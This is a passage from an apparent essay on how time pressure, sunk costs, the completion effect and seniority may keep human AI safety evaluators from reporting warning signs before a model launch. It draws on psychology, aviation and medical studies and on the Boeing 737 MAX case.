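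Even this small effect is open to doubt. The researchers assigned the dates at random, but the calculation uses how urgent the students felt the problem was, and conscientious people may both feel more urgency and report more readily. Even the 12-month group rated the urgency at about 5.1 out of 7, against 6.4 for the one-month group, so the study compares fairly urgent with very urgent. The 12-month version also said the defects posed little risk of delay, which makes them less worth reporting whatever the date.

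*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) raises a more serious problem. It repeated the older experiment by Smith and colleagues almost exactly. As before, people who thought that someone should report the bad news felt more responsible for reporting it within the organisation. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the reverse of the original result. Both routes in the calculation above depend on the link between responsibility and reluctance. If that link were also reversed in the CAPS scenario, urgency would make people more reluctant to report bad news. The replication used a different scenario, in which wrongdoing was an issue, so it doesn't refute Park and colleagues, but it makes their result look less secure.

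They nevertheless suggest that managers may hear more bad news by stressing how little time is left to fix defects before delivery. The experiment didn't test this, since no manager in it stressed the time left. A manager could also easily say "we only have a month" in a tone that discourages people from reporting problems.

### Hurrying past a man in a doorway

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) provides the classic evidence that people are less helpful when they are in a hurry. Darley also helped conduct the bystander research on which Dozier and Miceli based their model. The participants were students at Princeton Theological Seminary who believed they were in a study of religious education and careers. Each prepared a short talk, either on jobs for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim whom two religious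 men have passed by. An assistant then sent the student to another building to record the talk. On the way, the student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

The assistant told some students that they were already late, some that the other building was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. The percentages who helped imply these numbers:

| What the assistant said | Students | Offered help |
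|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Ready for you now | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Already late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Students who walked past the man but told someone in the next building about him also counted as helping, so the experiment measured a form of reporting as well as rescue.

The sample was very small. An error in the randomisation put more than half of the 40 students in the middle group, leaving few in the earliest and latest groups. An exact test comparing those two groups gives p = 0.04. If one more student in the latest group had helped, p would have been 0.14.

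*Good Samaritans in experiments*, a critical post on a discussion forum, accepts the effect of hurry but objects to much of the rest, including the study's best-known claim, that thinking about the Good Samaritan made no difference. Of the 19 students with that topic, 10 helped, compared with 6 of the other 21. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a sample of 40 could easily miss a real effect. So the study isn't good evidence that reminding evaluators why their work matters would be useless. The post also criticizes the helpfulness scale for mixing up noticing the man with deciding to help him.

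Jim Clark (2012), a psychology teacher, posted another reanalysis on an email list. Clark made up scores that closely matched the published averages, with seven students in every group, and got a clearer effect of hurry (p = 0.014). This suggests that the uneven group sizes didn't create the result. It can't replace a replication, because scores invented to match the original averages will reproduce any fluke in them.

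A recent experiment with a larger sample had a similar result, though its participants were four to six years old. In *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion* (Zha, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an adult knocked over a box of crayons in front of 153 children. Some of the children had just heard a countdown and a warning that their ride was about to leave, while others had been told there was plenty of time. Children scored 1 for helping unprompted, 0.5 for helping once the adult began to pick up the crayons, and 0 for not helping. Those under time pressure scored about a quarter of a point lower at every age. Zha and colleagues note that studies of adults conflict, with time pressure making people more cooperative in some and more selfish in others.

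The seminarians' later accounts may be more useful here than the percentages. Almost all of them remembered the man and agreed afterwards that he might have needed help, but many of those in a hurry hadn't realized this as they passed him. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and arrived looking agitated. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying to help the experimenter, who was depending on them. An evaluator hurrying to finish before a launch is in much the same position, because colleagues are waiting for a result.

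### What might reconcile the two results

Nobody in these studies compared the two situations directly, so what follows is inference.

The scenario told the CAPS students that they had found major defects, so they didn't have to notice anything themselves. Darley and Batson wanted their man to look ambiguous, possibly ill but possibly drunk or dangerous, and students had to interpret what they saw while walking past. The CAPS students also had time to think, and a deadline that people only read about can make a problem seem more important without leaving them less time to consider it. Evaluators in the last week before a launch are short of time, and many of their warning signs look more like the man in the doorway than like a major code defect. The auditors who overlooked hints of fraud under time pressure had a similar difficulty.

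The two cases also differed in how acting on the problem affected the schedule. The CAPS defects threatened the delivery date whether or not anyone mentioned them, and an early report was the best hope of meeting it. Stopping for the man could only make a late student later. In *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* (2025), people were more willing to help a friend when they didn't think of the help as coming out of their own time. The effect on the schedule seems to me the most important difference for AI, because a dangerous capability doesn't usually stop a model from working. The model could go out on Friday and please its customers unless someone's report delayed it.

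People's willingness to report a problem may also depend on whether there is still time to fix it. A month is long enough to repair a software module. The evaluator in the earlier hacking example has no time for a clean rerun before the launch, so they can only propose a delay when they report the bad news. If this is right, willingness to report might rise as a date approaches and then fall once too little time remains for a fix. Park and colleagues compared only one month with 12, so they couldn't have seen such a fall. They also suggest a reason to expect the opposite, which is that some people under pressure keep quiet while they look for a solution, and others report sooner because they have given up on finding one.

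Blame can also affect whether people report bad news. The CAPS students were more willing to report when a supplier was at fault. In the hacking example, someone on the evaluator's own team may have left the answer file on the test machine, and the evaluator would have to admit this to explain why the score is doubtful. An external evaluator who finds a flaw in a developer's model doesn't face this embarrassment, although they may have other reasons to be embarrassed.

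A close launch date should discourage reporting least when the fault is obvious, someone else caused it, and there is time to fix it. Evaluators would probably be more willing to report a safeguard that clearly fails a month before launch than an odd remark found in a transcript three days before.

### What people say they would do

Participants in the software experiments said what they would do, whereas Darley and Batson observed what people did. People tend to flatter themselves when they predict their own behavior. In another of Park's experiments, participants imagined finding a bug in financial software. In the scenario, their boss disliked hearing about anything that could delay a project, the company had fired employees for reporting such news, and nobody would ever know if they kept quiet. Their average willingness to report was still about 5.5 out of 7, even though some had read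 that the bug would ruin only one client in a billion. Employees in a real office like that would probably report bugs less readily than these answers suggest.

Two versions of a scenario can still be compared if people's answers are equally inflated in both. There is reason to doubt that they are when one version has a near deadline, because people seem to underestimate how much hurry affects behaviour. In *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982) had people read about the Darley and Batson study and then predict how others would act in similar situations. Their predictions only weakly reflected the study's finding about hurry. Someone who can't foresee the effect of hurry on a stranger, just after reading about it, probably can't foresee its effect on themselves. The CAPS result is therefore better evidence of what people think they ought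 to do near a deadline than of how many will do it.

### When the manager doesn't act

A report achieves nothing if the person who receives it carries on as before. Researchers call this the deaf effect.

Managers who ignore bad news also get less of it. Park tested this in a third experiment, using eight versions of a scenario about a troubled project. The versions varied three factors: the organisation's structure (how centralised its decisions were and whether staff had formal ways to send criticism upwards), whether managers rejected or invited criticism, and how much senior managers resembled their staff in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. All three affected what Park calls a climate of silence, a shared belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Where that belief was stronger, participants were less willing to report bad news, partly because they were less likely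 to think that they should. The experiment did not test what makes managers unreceptive.

Executives who seem to ignore bad news may sometimes have received a softened version of it. Park cites research showing that bad news about software projects can become severely distorted as it moves up the hierarchy. An evaluator who thinks "this model may be able to break into a network" might write that one result "would benefit from further investigation". An executive who reads that sentence four days before a launch could reasonably schedule the investigation for afterwards.

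False alarms are another likely cause, though this too is inference. In the earlier worked example, most alarms were false even under the best policy. A manager who has postponed three launches for models that turned out to be safe will find the fourth warning less convincing. The evaluator can't easily regain that trust by raising fewer alarms, because they would then miss more of the dangerous models.

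## Sunk costs and projects that are almost finished

When a worrying report arrives just before a launch, both the manager who receives it and the evaluator who wrote it know what the model cost to train. The money already spent is a bad reason to go ahead, but it is easy to confuse with a better one, that little work remains. Both reasons become more appealing as a project nears its end, and many experiments on the subject don't separate them.

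### What past spending should and shouldn't change

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. It is the same whatever anyone does next, so, unlike a future cost, it can't be a reason to choose one option over another.

Suppose a company has spent $300 million training a model, and an evaluator finds a warning sign ten days before launch. Another month of safety work would cost $4 million in salaries and computing, and the company would lose $36 million in sales, so the delay costs $40 million. If the danger is real and the company releases the model anyway, the harm will come to $1 billion. The extra month would give the team an 80 per cent chance of finding and fixing a real problem. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the month is worth its cost when

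p × 0.8 × $1,000 million > $40 million,

which means when p is above 5 per cent. The $300 million appears nowhere in the calculation. If training had cost $30 million or $3 billion, the answer would still be 5 per cent. If the delay cost $80 million, however, the answer would rise to 10 per cent. And if the only possible fix were to train the model again, the second $300 million would count, because nobody has spent it yet.

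Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) gives the example of California's computer system for child support. The state signed a $75.5 million contract in 1992, continued through cost overruns and political fights, and cancelled the project in 1997 after spending $100 million. Sunk costs are one of several possible causes of escalation. For example, the people in charge may never have heard the bad news because of the mum effect, which is people's reluctance to pass on bad news.

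### The aircraft that a rival had already beaten

The best-known experiments on sunk costs are in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). In one, students imagined being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 per cent complete when another firm began selling a similar plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85 per cent) would spend the last tenth of the research funds to finish their own plane. Other students read that an employee had just proposed spending the company's last $1 million of research funds on such a plane, with the same superior rival already on sale. Only 10 of 60 (17 per cent) would spend the money.

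The second group might have refused because a $1 million plane sounded shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer ran that version again with a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. When new students advised a company called Acme instead of imagining that they ran it, 64 per cent would finish the plane and 5 per cent would start it. Sunk costs may therefore influence an outside adviser slightly less, but they still have an effect.

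Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, and their answers may matter more for AI evaluators than the choice itself. Those with a nearly finished plane gave it 41 per cent on average, and those with only a proposal gave it 34 per cent, although the facts about the rival were identical. The experiment can't show whether optimism led people to continue or whether they became optimistic to justify continuing. In either case, a commitment seems to have changed what people believed as well as what they chose.

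They also tested real behaviour by randomly giving some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 for those who had paid less. This difference was only just significant in a sample of 54, and there was no significant difference over the last five plays.

Knowing about the error doesn't seem to prevent it. On a question about two ski trips booked for the same weekend, students who had studied sunk costs in an economics course that semester did no better than psychology students who had never taken one. Arkes and Blumer think people continue because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the money. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's later studies on the wish to avoid waste and replicated two, which gives this idea some support.

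### Responsibility for the first decision

If people continue failing projects to avoid admitting a mistake, those who made the original decision should be the most likely to continue. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, tested this with 240 business students, who played a financial executive at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should receive a large research budget. The rest read that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw either good or bad results for the chosen division and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million.

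This result has not replicated well. Keil and colleagues cite two early attempts, from 1985 and 1993, that failed to find escalation under very similar conditions. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues tested 365 participants, who simply invested more in the more promising projects. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Personal responsibility may well matter in some settings, but it would be rash to base a theory of evaluators on it.

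### Money spent or work nearly done?

The aircraft scenario doesn't separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being nearly finished. The students who wanted to finish the plane had spent a lot of money, but they also had a plane that was 90 per cent built. In most projects spending and progress rise together, so a study that varies only one of them in its description will usually suggest a change in the other as well. But a project can use up 90 per cent of its budget and be only a tenth finished, or be nearly finished after spending very little.

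In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland used scenarios about a research and development project to vary separately how much had been spent and how close the project was to completion. People's willingness to continue seemed to depend on how close the project was to completion rather than on how much they had spent. Garland and Conlon repeated and extended the work in *Too Close to Quit* (1998), with experienced bank managers, advanced MBA students and Chinese graduate students. Completion mattered a great deal in these groups too, and there was no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. Garland and Conlon suggest that finishing gradually replaces the goals a project began with, such as making a profit, which is known as the completion effect.

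Keil and colleagues found similar evidence when they surveyed information systems auditors about real software projects. They estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of such projects escalate to some degree. Of the four theories they tested, the completion effect best distinguished the projects that had escalated from those that hadn't, with a measure of it correctly classifying over 70 per cent of each kind. However, the auditors were describing these projects in hindsight, and someone who knows that a project dragged on may remember it as having always seemed nearly done.

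*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 estimates and found a moderate average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the effect was 0.44, which means the average person who had already invested money was keener to continue than about 67 per cent of people who had invested little or none. The effect was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment, and familiarity with economics didn't significantly reduce it. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil) combined 20 experiments and found a large effect.

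Roth and colleagues warn that their figures, particularly those for continuing projects, are net effects, so they may include people's desire to finish as well as the effect of sunk costs. Most of the studies used imaginary scenarios, and only three samples in the project group were non-students familiar with economic decisions. In a computer game where players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, most ignored what the voyage had cost when deciding whether to leave.

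In 2012, Sleesman and colleagues published a broader meta-analysis of the causes of escalation. According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical essay on the subject, the causes they found included people protecting their image, employees whose interests differ from their employer's, and a lack of information or alternatives. Some of these are not errors of reasoning. An executive who keeps a doomed project alive to save their own job, for example, may be acting rationally in their own interest.

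Being close to finishing a project may also affect what people report. *The Consequences of Completion* (Jensen and colleagues, 2011) found a link in three studies between a project's level of completion and decision makers' tendency to conceal negative information. According to a blog post about the research, *Your project teams may be hiding problems and negative information* (2011), 81 per cent of undergraduates were likely to hide problems when a project was 90 per cent complete, compared with 37.5 per cent when it was 10 per cent complete. Those percentages could have come from groups as small as 16 people, so the exact gap deserves little trust.

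The direction of this effect is still hard to reconcile with the CAPS experiment, in which students who felt more urgency were slightly more willing to report software defects. One possible explanation is that the CAPS students read about time and the danger of late delivery, not about how much of the work was done. A near deadline can make people feel they must fix a problem now, while a nearly complete project can make them reluctant to disrupt it. Evaluators face both pressures before the launch of an AI model.

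### Pressing on with a landing

Aviation researchers call the same pull "plan continuation", which means sticking with the original plan after conditions have changed and it no longer suits them. Judith Orasanu and colleagues at NASA found that this was the most common kind of decision error in the airline accidents they examined. Accident files are a biased sample, though, because they leave out the crews who continued and landed safely.

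In 1999, Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory matched weather radar to the tracks of ordinary flights into Dallas–Fort Worth. They counted nearly 2,000 encounters between arriving aircraft and thunderstorm cells. In about two-thirds of them, the pilots flew through the storm. Pilots were more likely to do so when they were close to the airport, running more than 15 minutes late, following another aircraft or flying after dark.

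The effect of distance from the runway looks very much like the completion effect in professionals doing their real jobs, but it has other possible explanations. A pilot near the runway has less room to turn, and one following another plane has some evidence that the route is passable. The effect of lateness is harder to justify, because a storm is no weaker when the flight is behind schedule.

Airlines also set limits in advance. By a certain height, the aircraft must be at the right speed, on the right path and descending at a safe rate. Otherwise, the crew should abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews went around in only about 3 per cent of approaches that failed these criteria. Most of the other landings ended without incident, which is part of the problem, because each one leads the crew to think the limit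 was too strict.

Pilots who press on are risking their own lives, so selfishness can't be the main explanation. An AI evaluator who cared as much about the public as a pilot does about the passengers might still be drawn towards finishing. The comparison is limited because a plane has to land before its fuel runs out and a go-around has its own risks, whereas a company can delay releasing a model for another month.

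### What evaluators are committed to

Almost all experiments on sunk costs offer a choice between continuing and stopping. Evaluators near a launch more often face a choice between releasing now and working longer, and it is less obvious how sunk costs would affect that choice. Another month of safety work is a further investment in the model, and Staw's students responded to failure by spending more. Someone who badly wants to avoid wasting $300 million would probably resist canceling the model but might willingly spend $40 million more to rescue it.

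The completion effect is more likely than sunk costs to create resistance to delay. If the goal is to finish, and finishing means launching, then a month of extra work is an obstacle even when it protects the original investment. None of the experiments above offered people this choice, so this is an inference. It implies that the same warning sign will meet more resistance in the last week than at the first snapshot, even if nobody mentions what training cost.

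Evaluators also have commitments of their own, which can cause false alarms as well as missed dangers. An evaluator who cleared an earlier snapshot may have to explain why a problem in the release candidate wasn't visible before. If Staw was right about responsibility, this evaluator will look harder than a newcomer for an innocent explanation. An evaluator who spent three months building a test may want to believe that its first alarming result is real, because a bug would mean that the three months had produced nothing.

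An evaluation is a project too. In the earlier hacking example, four days before launch, most of the system card is written and all the other tests are done. A clean rerun would reopen a section that everyone thought was finished.

If responsibility for earlier decisions is the main problem, a company could hand the decision to new people. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found conditional support for this in a working organisation. Handing over the decision should do less to reduce the completion effect, because the new people would still know that the launch was on Friday.

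### When finishing is the right decision

It is often sensible to finish a project that is nearly complete. A company should not start developing a product that will cost $150 million and bring $100 million in benefits. But if it has already spent $140 million, it should spend the last $10 million, even though the project as a whole will lose money. The remaining cost falls as the work proceeds, so the case for continuing gets stronger without any sunk cost fallacy. Finishing the aircraft would also be sensible if the students thought it would sell for more than the final tenth would cost to build.

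Past spending can also be informative. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues (2007) that a larger investment usually means success is closer, and that people with less time left have less reason to switch to something new. A promise to customers is another legitimate reason to continue, because breaking it would do damage later.

The cost of finishing a model shrinks as the launch approaches, but the harm from a dangerous release does not. Suppose the product with $10 million left to spend is an AI model, and a warning sign raises the expected harm from releasing it from zero to $120 million. The company should stop, or find a way to reduce the harm, even though the model is almost finished. A high training bill doesn't suggest that the warning is false either. If anything, a model that cost more to train is likely to be more capable, which makes a warning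 about a dangerous capability easier to believe.

People can test for sunk-cost reasoning by changing the figure for past spending and seeing whether the recommendation changes. They can also imagine that the company received the finished model as a gift, and ask whether they would release it today. To check for the completion effect, they can ask whether the same result would have stopped work on the first snapshot. If it would have, someone should be able to name the future cost that has changed since then and estimate its size.

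These checks won't catch the kind of optimism that Arkes and Blumer found. An evaluator might put the chance of danger at 3 per cent when they would have said 8 per cent a month earlier on the same evidence. They can then ignore the training bill and still conclude that the delay isn't worth $40 million, as they would if the model had been a gift. The only way to notice the change is to compare the 3 per cent with an estimate from someone who doesn't know the launch date, or with one the evaluator wrote down earlier. This is also a reason to set minimum targets in advance.

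## How seniority and dependence on an employer silence concerns

An evaluator who thinks a model is more dangerous than their colleagues do usually has to tell someone more senior at the same company. Researchers in medicine and aviation use the term authority gradient for the difference in rank or power between the person with a concern and the person who decides. A steep gradient can make people fear the consequences of speaking up. It can also make them doubt their concern, because they assume a senior person who seems untroubled has already considered it.

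Fear and doubt often occur together. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, discusses a medical student who sees what may be an unsafe practice. He is near the bottom of the hospital hierarchy, and he suspects that his worry is unfounded, since the procedure may not require sterile technique. A promise not to punish him would ease his fear, but he would still be unsure whether the practice was unsafe.

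Deferring to a senior person can be reasonable. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a test result reflects a real danger, but the head of safety seems calm. If the head has read the logs, and would stay calm in 10 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 80 per cent where it isn't, then the odds of danger fall by a factor of eight, and the evaluator should now put the chance at about 5 per cent. But if the head has read only a summary that omits the result, their calm is no evidence, and the evaluator should stay at 30 per cent. Often the evaluator won't know which of these the head has read. The head's calm may also discourage staff from mentioning the problem, so that the head stays calm because they haven't heard about it.

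### Captains and first officers

The captain and first officer of an airliner take turns flying, and whoever isn't flying is supposed to watch for the other's mistakes and challenge them. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates crashes, examined how this worked in 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 for which it had found the crew at least partly responsible (*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, 1994).

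In 31 of the 37 accidents, someone failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. First officers made 54 of the 70 such failures. About nine in ten of the unchallenged errors caused or contributed to an accident.

Crews are less likely to challenge a bad decision than a mistake in procedure. The NTSB recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach, but for only 11 of the 73 errors in procedure, such as leaving out a callout. Telling the captain to abandon a landing questions the captain's judgment in a way that pointing out a forgotten switch does not. In 20 of the 28 unchallenged decisions, the error was a failure to act. The NTSB suggests that these errors are especially hard to challenge because there may be no obvious moment to speak, so the first officer waits, hoping the captain will fix the problem. Evaluators can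 wait in the same way when a launch is going ahead as planned, since there is usually another meeting at which they could object.

The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains fly only about half the time. Captains tend to take the controls in bad weather and on the ground, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which such circumstances might explain the pattern. The captain was flying in 13 of the other 15. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be flying, the captain would have been flying in 13 or more of the 15 about once in 270 times. The NTSB drew no conclusion from this pattern, which fits the idea that juniors hesitate to correct seniors. But flying also takes up attention that a captain needs for making decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying.

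Of the 31 flights whose timing the NTSB could establish, 17 (55 per cent) were also running late. The NTSB compared them with ordinary December flights at the largest US airports, where delays are common. Depending on the year, 17 to 28 per cent of those flights left late and 21 to 35 per cent arrived late. If the comparison is fair, late flights had accidents of this kind at roughly two to six times the rate of punctual ones. But storms and mechanical faults can both delay a flight and make it more dangerous. Weather was a factor in seven of the 17 accidents on late flights, and the NTSB said only that the figures were "not inconsistent with" anecdotes about hurried crews.

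The NTSB's sample, like the accident files on crews who pressed on with a landing, leaves out the flights that ended safely, so its 31 out of 37 doesn't show that first officers usually keep quiet. Suppose captains make 1,000 serious errors and first officers challenge 900 of them. If 1 per cent of the challenged errors and 30 per cent of the unchallenged ones end in an accident, nine accidents will follow a challenge and 30 will follow silence. Investigators would find silence in 77 per cent of the accidents, even though first officers had challenged 90 per cent of the errors.

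The NTSB's review of accidents doesn't show that rank caused the silence. The NTSB couldn't tell from the records whether a first officer had noticed an error and said nothing or had missed it. More than half of the first officers whose experience it could check were in their first year in the job, and seven of 16 crews were on their first flight together, compared with an estimated 3 to 11 per cent of crews at four airlines. Captains were the monitoring pilot at the end of only seven flights, but they account for about ten of the 70 failures to challenge errors, nearly as many per accident as first officers. At least some of the problem must therefore be that watching another person work is difficult.

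### A doctor's order over the telephone

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can stage a senior person's mistake and see how everyone else responds. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the best-known example. Charles Hofling's team had a man telephone 22 nurses on night duty, introduce himself as a doctor they hadn't met, and ask them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade telephone orders. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them. (The drug was a harmless placebo.)

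When researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. They were mostly students at a different hospital, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason to distrust what people say they would do.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they hadn't noticed the dose was too high. The rest said they had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of inattention, deference and fear of an angry doctor.

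In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for too much Valium, a drug they knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose. JoVE, a scientific video publisher, attributes this to the chance to talk to colleagues. That is plausible, but these nurses also knew more about the drug and the doctor than Hofling's did, and any of these differences could explain the result. An evaluator's position is more like that of Hofling's nurses when the result is unfamiliar and the project is too secret to discuss, and closer to that of Rank and Jacobson's when the benchmark is well understood and there is a colleague to ask.

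Simply Psychology also describes a more recent experiment, by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), in which 48 medical teams practised resuscitating a child. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment, and 24 teams followed the order. Teams did so more often when the actor behaved more hierarchically, although the researchers didn't assign that behaviour at random.

### Hints instead of objections

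Evaluators more often have to decide whether to interrupt what a senior colleague is doing than whether to obey an order. *Do Residents and Nurses Communicate Safety Relevant Concerns?* reports on a simulated emergency in which 59 doctors and 18 nursing staff worked with a senior doctor they knew. On the researchers' instructions, the senior doctor created seven dangerous situations, including two orders for potentially fatal drugs.

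When participants could fix a problem without saying anything, 65 per cent did so. When they had to speak up to fix it, they recognised the need to intervene in 66 per cent of situations but challenged the senior doctor in 28 per cent. Of those challenges, 35 per cent were indirect and 25 per cent raised the problem, then dropped it. Only 40 per cent were clear and persistent, or about 11 per cent of situations.

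When asked why they had kept quiet, participants had no answer in 37 per cent of cases. In another 35 per cent, they had seen that the doctor's plan conflicted with what they knew and decided not to mention it. Only 12 per cent gave the doctor's authority as the reason, and 8 per cent said that senior doctors broke the rules every day anyway. These answers support an authority gradient less strongly than the low rate of challenges might suggest, although people may not recognise how rank affects them, or may not like to admit it.

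Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, found a higher rate of direct challenge among 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine, who had practised speaking up about two weeks before. Each student assisted an actor playing a senior doctor who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient, a mannequin, ran short of oxygen. Thirty-eight students (64 per cent) directly challenged the doctor, for example by saying he had to stop. The other 21 never did, although all 59 had realised the patient was in danger.

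These 21 weren't silent. On average, they made suggestions or asked questions four times and read out the oxygen level five times, while those who challenged the doctor did each about three times. One student told him that an oxygen level of 74 per cent was "a little low". When a supervisor made a dangerous decision in a simulation, some of the eight trainee obstetricians in *Facing hierarchy* also just reported clinical facts, while others chose and arranged the facts to sway the supervisor.

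A hint lets a junior person avoid a confrontation, but the senior person can easily miss it, just as an executive can miss the worry behind a softened report. But these experiments can't show how often hints work. Violato and colleagues had told their actor to brush off questions and suggestions, so a polite hint could not succeed, whereas a real doctor might have responded to the first mention of the oxygen level. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, a study of a simulated birth, argues that researchers have dismissed indirect challenges because of a few famous disasters. The main reason its participants gave for hinting or saying nothing was that the awake patient could hear them.

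Violato and colleagues found that a bystander made students more likely to challenge the doctor. They added an actor playing the patient's distraught sister to distract some of the students, and expected fewer challenges. But 25 of the 29 students in that group challenged the doctor, compared with 13 of the other 30. Most of the difference came from the respiratory therapy students. Perhaps it is harder to stay silent in front of someone who will suffer if the patient dies, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. By contrast, the people whom a dangerous model might harm aren't in the launch meeting and usually can't be identified in advance.

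Trainees' willingness to speak up also depends on the concern. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a research review, reports that 71 per cent were willing to raise a threat to patient safety, but only 20 per cent would confront a senior doctor about unprofessional behaviour. Rank affected both kinds of concern. *To err is human. To speak up?*, an American Medical Association article, reports that trainees were much less likely to mention even a safety threat when a senior doctor was responsible than when a fellow trainee was. If evaluators are similar, they will find it easier to say that a score looks high than that their manager is rushing the review.

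### Beliefs about when it is safe to speak

Many of the people in these experiments couldn't explain their silence. One possible reason is that they were following rules that they had never put into words. James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) investigated such rules in *Implicit Voice Theories*, using interviews at a large technology company and a series of surveys. They identified five common beliefs:

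- The boss will take criticism of a project or procedure personally.
- People shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- They shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- They shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to keep quiet at work. The surveys relied on self-reports, so they can't establish that the beliefs caused the silence. But they help explain how employees can hold back under a manager who has never punished anyone, since they may have learned these beliefs in an earlier job or at school.

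The belief that people need solid data or a solution before speaking up is probably the most harmful one near a launch. It is a sensible rule for most of the year, because it stops people from wasting a manager's time. But an evaluator with a doubtful result and no time to rerun the test has neither, and so will feel least entitled to speak when a delay is the only way to get them.

### Certifying an employer's aircraft

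An AI developer may gain from its evaluators' silence, at least until something goes wrong, whereas a hospital gains nothing when a nurse gives an overdose. The closest parallel in aviation is the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives" and set the schedule for the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

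Boeing surveyed employees in November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the plane. Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the congressmen who led an investigation into the crashes, wrote in a letter to colleagues that 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) discusses the survey and a countdown clock in a chapter on production pressure.

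The percentages describe only the employees who answered, and they may not be typical. Employees with a grievance may be keener to fill in a survey, while those who are afraid to report pressure may also be afraid to mention it in a questionnaire from their employer. The two figures don't show how many people both felt pressure and feared reporting it, and some of the 29 per cent may never have felt any. Without comparable figures from other manufacturers, it is hard to tell whether Boeing was unusual. The reports of pressure also don't show that anyone approved an unsafe design. The House Transportation Committee noted when it released the final report that the committee's majority staff had written it, so it gives one party's account.

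Even so, a system that relies on employees to report pressure has a problem if more than a quarter of respondents worry about reporting it. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA was still concerned after the crashes, sending Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on employees in the certification unit.

According to Business Jet Traveler, the House report describes an authorized representative who raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate design changes. An employee who has told their own company may feel they have done their duty. An AI evaluator could easily feel the same after mentioning a problem to a manager, even if the company never tells anyone outside.

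Boeing's representatives had advantages over most in-house AI evaluators, because they acted for a government agency as well as for Boeing and could point to detailed regulations when they objected. But an experienced AI evaluator may find another job more easily than an engineer who specialises in certifying large aircraft, and so have less to fear from an angry employer. External evaluators don't draw a salary from the developer, but they depend on it for access to the next model. No study compares how often these groups keep quiet about their concerns.

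### When experts and supervisors object

The 737 MAX case suggests that giving safety evaluators more senior titles would not fully solve the problem. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports a House committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". These experts didn't work for Boeing and had told their superiors what they thought. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, a supervisor on the MAX assembly line also took serious safety concerns, including schedule pressure, to Boeing's senior management. The supervisor's warning concerned production rather than the flight-control software, so acting on it might not have prevented the crash.

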